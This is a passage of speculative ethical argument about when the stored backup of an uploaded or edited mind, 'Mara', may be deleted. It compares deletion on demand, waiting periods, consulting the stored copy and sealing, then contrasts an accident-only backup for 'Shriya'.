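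Deletion on demand gives the edited Mara the most freedom and is the easiest rule to apply. But it lets an employer who talked her into a bad edit make that edit permanent by persuading her to request deletion.

A waiting period before deletion would help if the mind were frightened, depressed or under threat, because those conditions may pass. The custodian should ask again at the end of the wait whether the mind wants its backup deleted. Waiting would do little about an edit that made the mind content with having been edited, since the mind would be just as content a year later.

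The stored Mara's agreement would be the best evidence that both versions accept deletion. Her refusal would be weaker evidence, as it would be in a consultation about the edit. If the holders are already consulting her about the edit, they should ask about deletion in the same session to avoid waking her twice. If she objects to ever being reloaded, MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposed ban would apply to her directly. The custodian would also have to decide what to do with the consulted copy, since keeping that copy after deleting the original would leave the ambitious Mara in storage.

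Sealing keeps the file but forbids anyone to run it. If nobody can ever open the seal, Mara is paying to store something that can't help her. If someone can open it, a future court or government might order them to do so, and the edited Mara would not have the lasting exit she wanted. A seal therefore works better as a temporary measure during a dispute.

For Mara, the holders should lock the backup when she asks for its deletion, allowing only the consultation or examination her case requires. If the stored Mara agrees, they can destroy the key after the one-year wait, provided six of the seven, including the advocate, approve. If the stored Mara refuses or nobody consults her, the trustee should keep the file until the trust ends. After that, the edited Mara could delete it without anyone's permission, on terms her earlier self had accepted.

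A backup made only for accidents needs less protection from its owner than one made to guard against a later version of that owner. Shriya made hers only for accidents, so she should be able to delete it after a short wait. Before deleting it, the custodian should make sure that she isn't acting under threat or during a temporary depression, and that she understands what she would lose in another parachuting accident without a backup.
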